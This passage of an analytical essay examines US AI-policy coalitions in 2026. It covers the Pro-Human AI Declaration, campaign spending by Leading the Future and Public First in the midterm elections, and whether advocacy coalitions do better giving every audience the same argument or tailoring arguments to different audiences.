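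The second coalition was smaller but still politically mixed. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, signed its letter along with Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute. The letter mostly makes a security argument, warning of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The organisations kept their separate reasons for caring about AI but signed the same argument.

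### The "pro-human" alliance

In March 2026 a much broader group published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, as well as trade unions, evangelical leaders and AI researchers. They wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute press release *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

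"Pro-human" is broad enough to cover nearly all of their reasons. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wanted AI to serve the family and the American worker. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, spoke of harm to children, lost jobs and power in the hands of a few billionaires. The principles range from labels on AI-generated content to the conditional ban on superintelligence that the Statement on Superintelligence had called for.

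Agreement fell as the principles became more specific. In the organisers' own polling, 83 percent of likely voters agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, while 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the Declaration but added that some provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration". A business, a union and a parent whose child has died are most likely to disagree about liability, because it determines who pays.

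The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate organisation with more than 50 member groups. Its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. It plans to coordinate policy work and develop campaigns with messages that research has found effective. It also wants to design "safe, open, and fair" AI systems and increase demand for them. Members that build such systems could profit from rules that favoured those systems. An advocate who checks OpenAI's proposals for self-interest should therefore check the coalition's too, though the possible profit is no reason to doubt its members' sincerity.

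### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides set up groups to spend on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. On the other side, Democrat Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Republican Chris Stewart, both former congressmen, founded Public First. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy group.

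The industry was therefore paying for both campaigns. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The accusation has some basis, since Anthropic sells AI to customers who care about safety, and strict rules might hurt its rivals more. But the same rules would bind Anthropic, and voters can judge a testing law without deciding what motivates the company.

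Both networks used separate groups for each party. Leading the Future had Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, while Public First's allies were Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. The names of the last two appeal to different frames. Other groups relied more on threats than persuasion. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that a month before the election, Guardrails Action warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety rules.

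Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI as an issue seemed to decide few races apart from some local contests and ballot measures.

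A campaign group's record of wins is weak evidence that its message worked. Groups often back candidates who are likely to win anyway, and a national swing to the Democrats would have improved the record of any group that backed more of them. The election matters more because it affects who will control the committees. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Any such law will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so its supporters will need Republican help.

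### One argument, several, or a sequence

A coalition can ask all its members to make the same argument, give each audience a different one, or start with present harms and move on to future ones.

**One shared argument** is the easiest to defend in public, because nobody can catch the coalition contradicting itself. But any specific argument will probably attract some people and repel others, as the climate argument did in Europe. "Keep humans in control" may be vague enough to avoid this, but it does little to help a legislator choose between two bills.

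Using separate arguments for separate audiences should do better in theory. Based on Lindahl and colleagues' figures, a campaign that gave the climate argument to the climate and energy groups and the security argument to everyone else would raise average support by an estimated 0.058 + 0.016 = 0.074 on the seven-point scale, or just over one point out of 100, compared with using energy security for the whole population. That assumes perfect targeting, which no campaign achieves. Tappin and colleagues (2023) found larger benefits from matching political adverts to individuals, but mainly on one of the two issues they studied.

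Making separate arguments to different groups may be more useful with organisations and legislators than with voters. A union, a church and a retired general each need a reason that the people they answer to will recognise. PEPFAR had both religious and security-minded supporters for years, and neither group had to replace its own reason with the other's.

**A sequence** starts with harms that people already recognise, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm, then argues that the same companies can't be trusted with more powerful systems. A real incident can connect the two, as the Hugging Face break-in did for conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. The campaign may never reach the second stage, a risk also seen with California's child-safety laws. The exemption in Trump's order increases that risk, because Congress could address the familiar harms while blocking states from regulating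 more powerful systems.

A campaign that makes several arguments, at once or in sequence, must also expect audiences to compare them. Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, found that voters rarely preferred appeals aimed at their own group to general ones. Voters who saw an appeal meant for another group penalised the candidate enough to cancel the benefit of targeting.

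Opponents and journalists can make the comparison even if voters don't. Think Big attacked Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress, over his former employer Palantir's work for immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers. Supporters of regulation can also be accused of inconsistency. Public Citizen endorsed the Declaration, which rejects a race to superintelligence, and six months later signed the letter expressing hope that the government would "maintain its lead over China in the AI race". Wanting American companies to lead in AI is consistent with wanting them never to build superintelligence, but an opponent could quote the two statements together without that explanation.

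A coalition can safely give different audiences different reasons if all the reasons can be true together and it could share them all with every audience. For example, it can tell parents that testing protects children and generals that testing reveals dangerous capabilities. But it can't safely tell unions that a law will slow automation and employers that the same law will speed it up.
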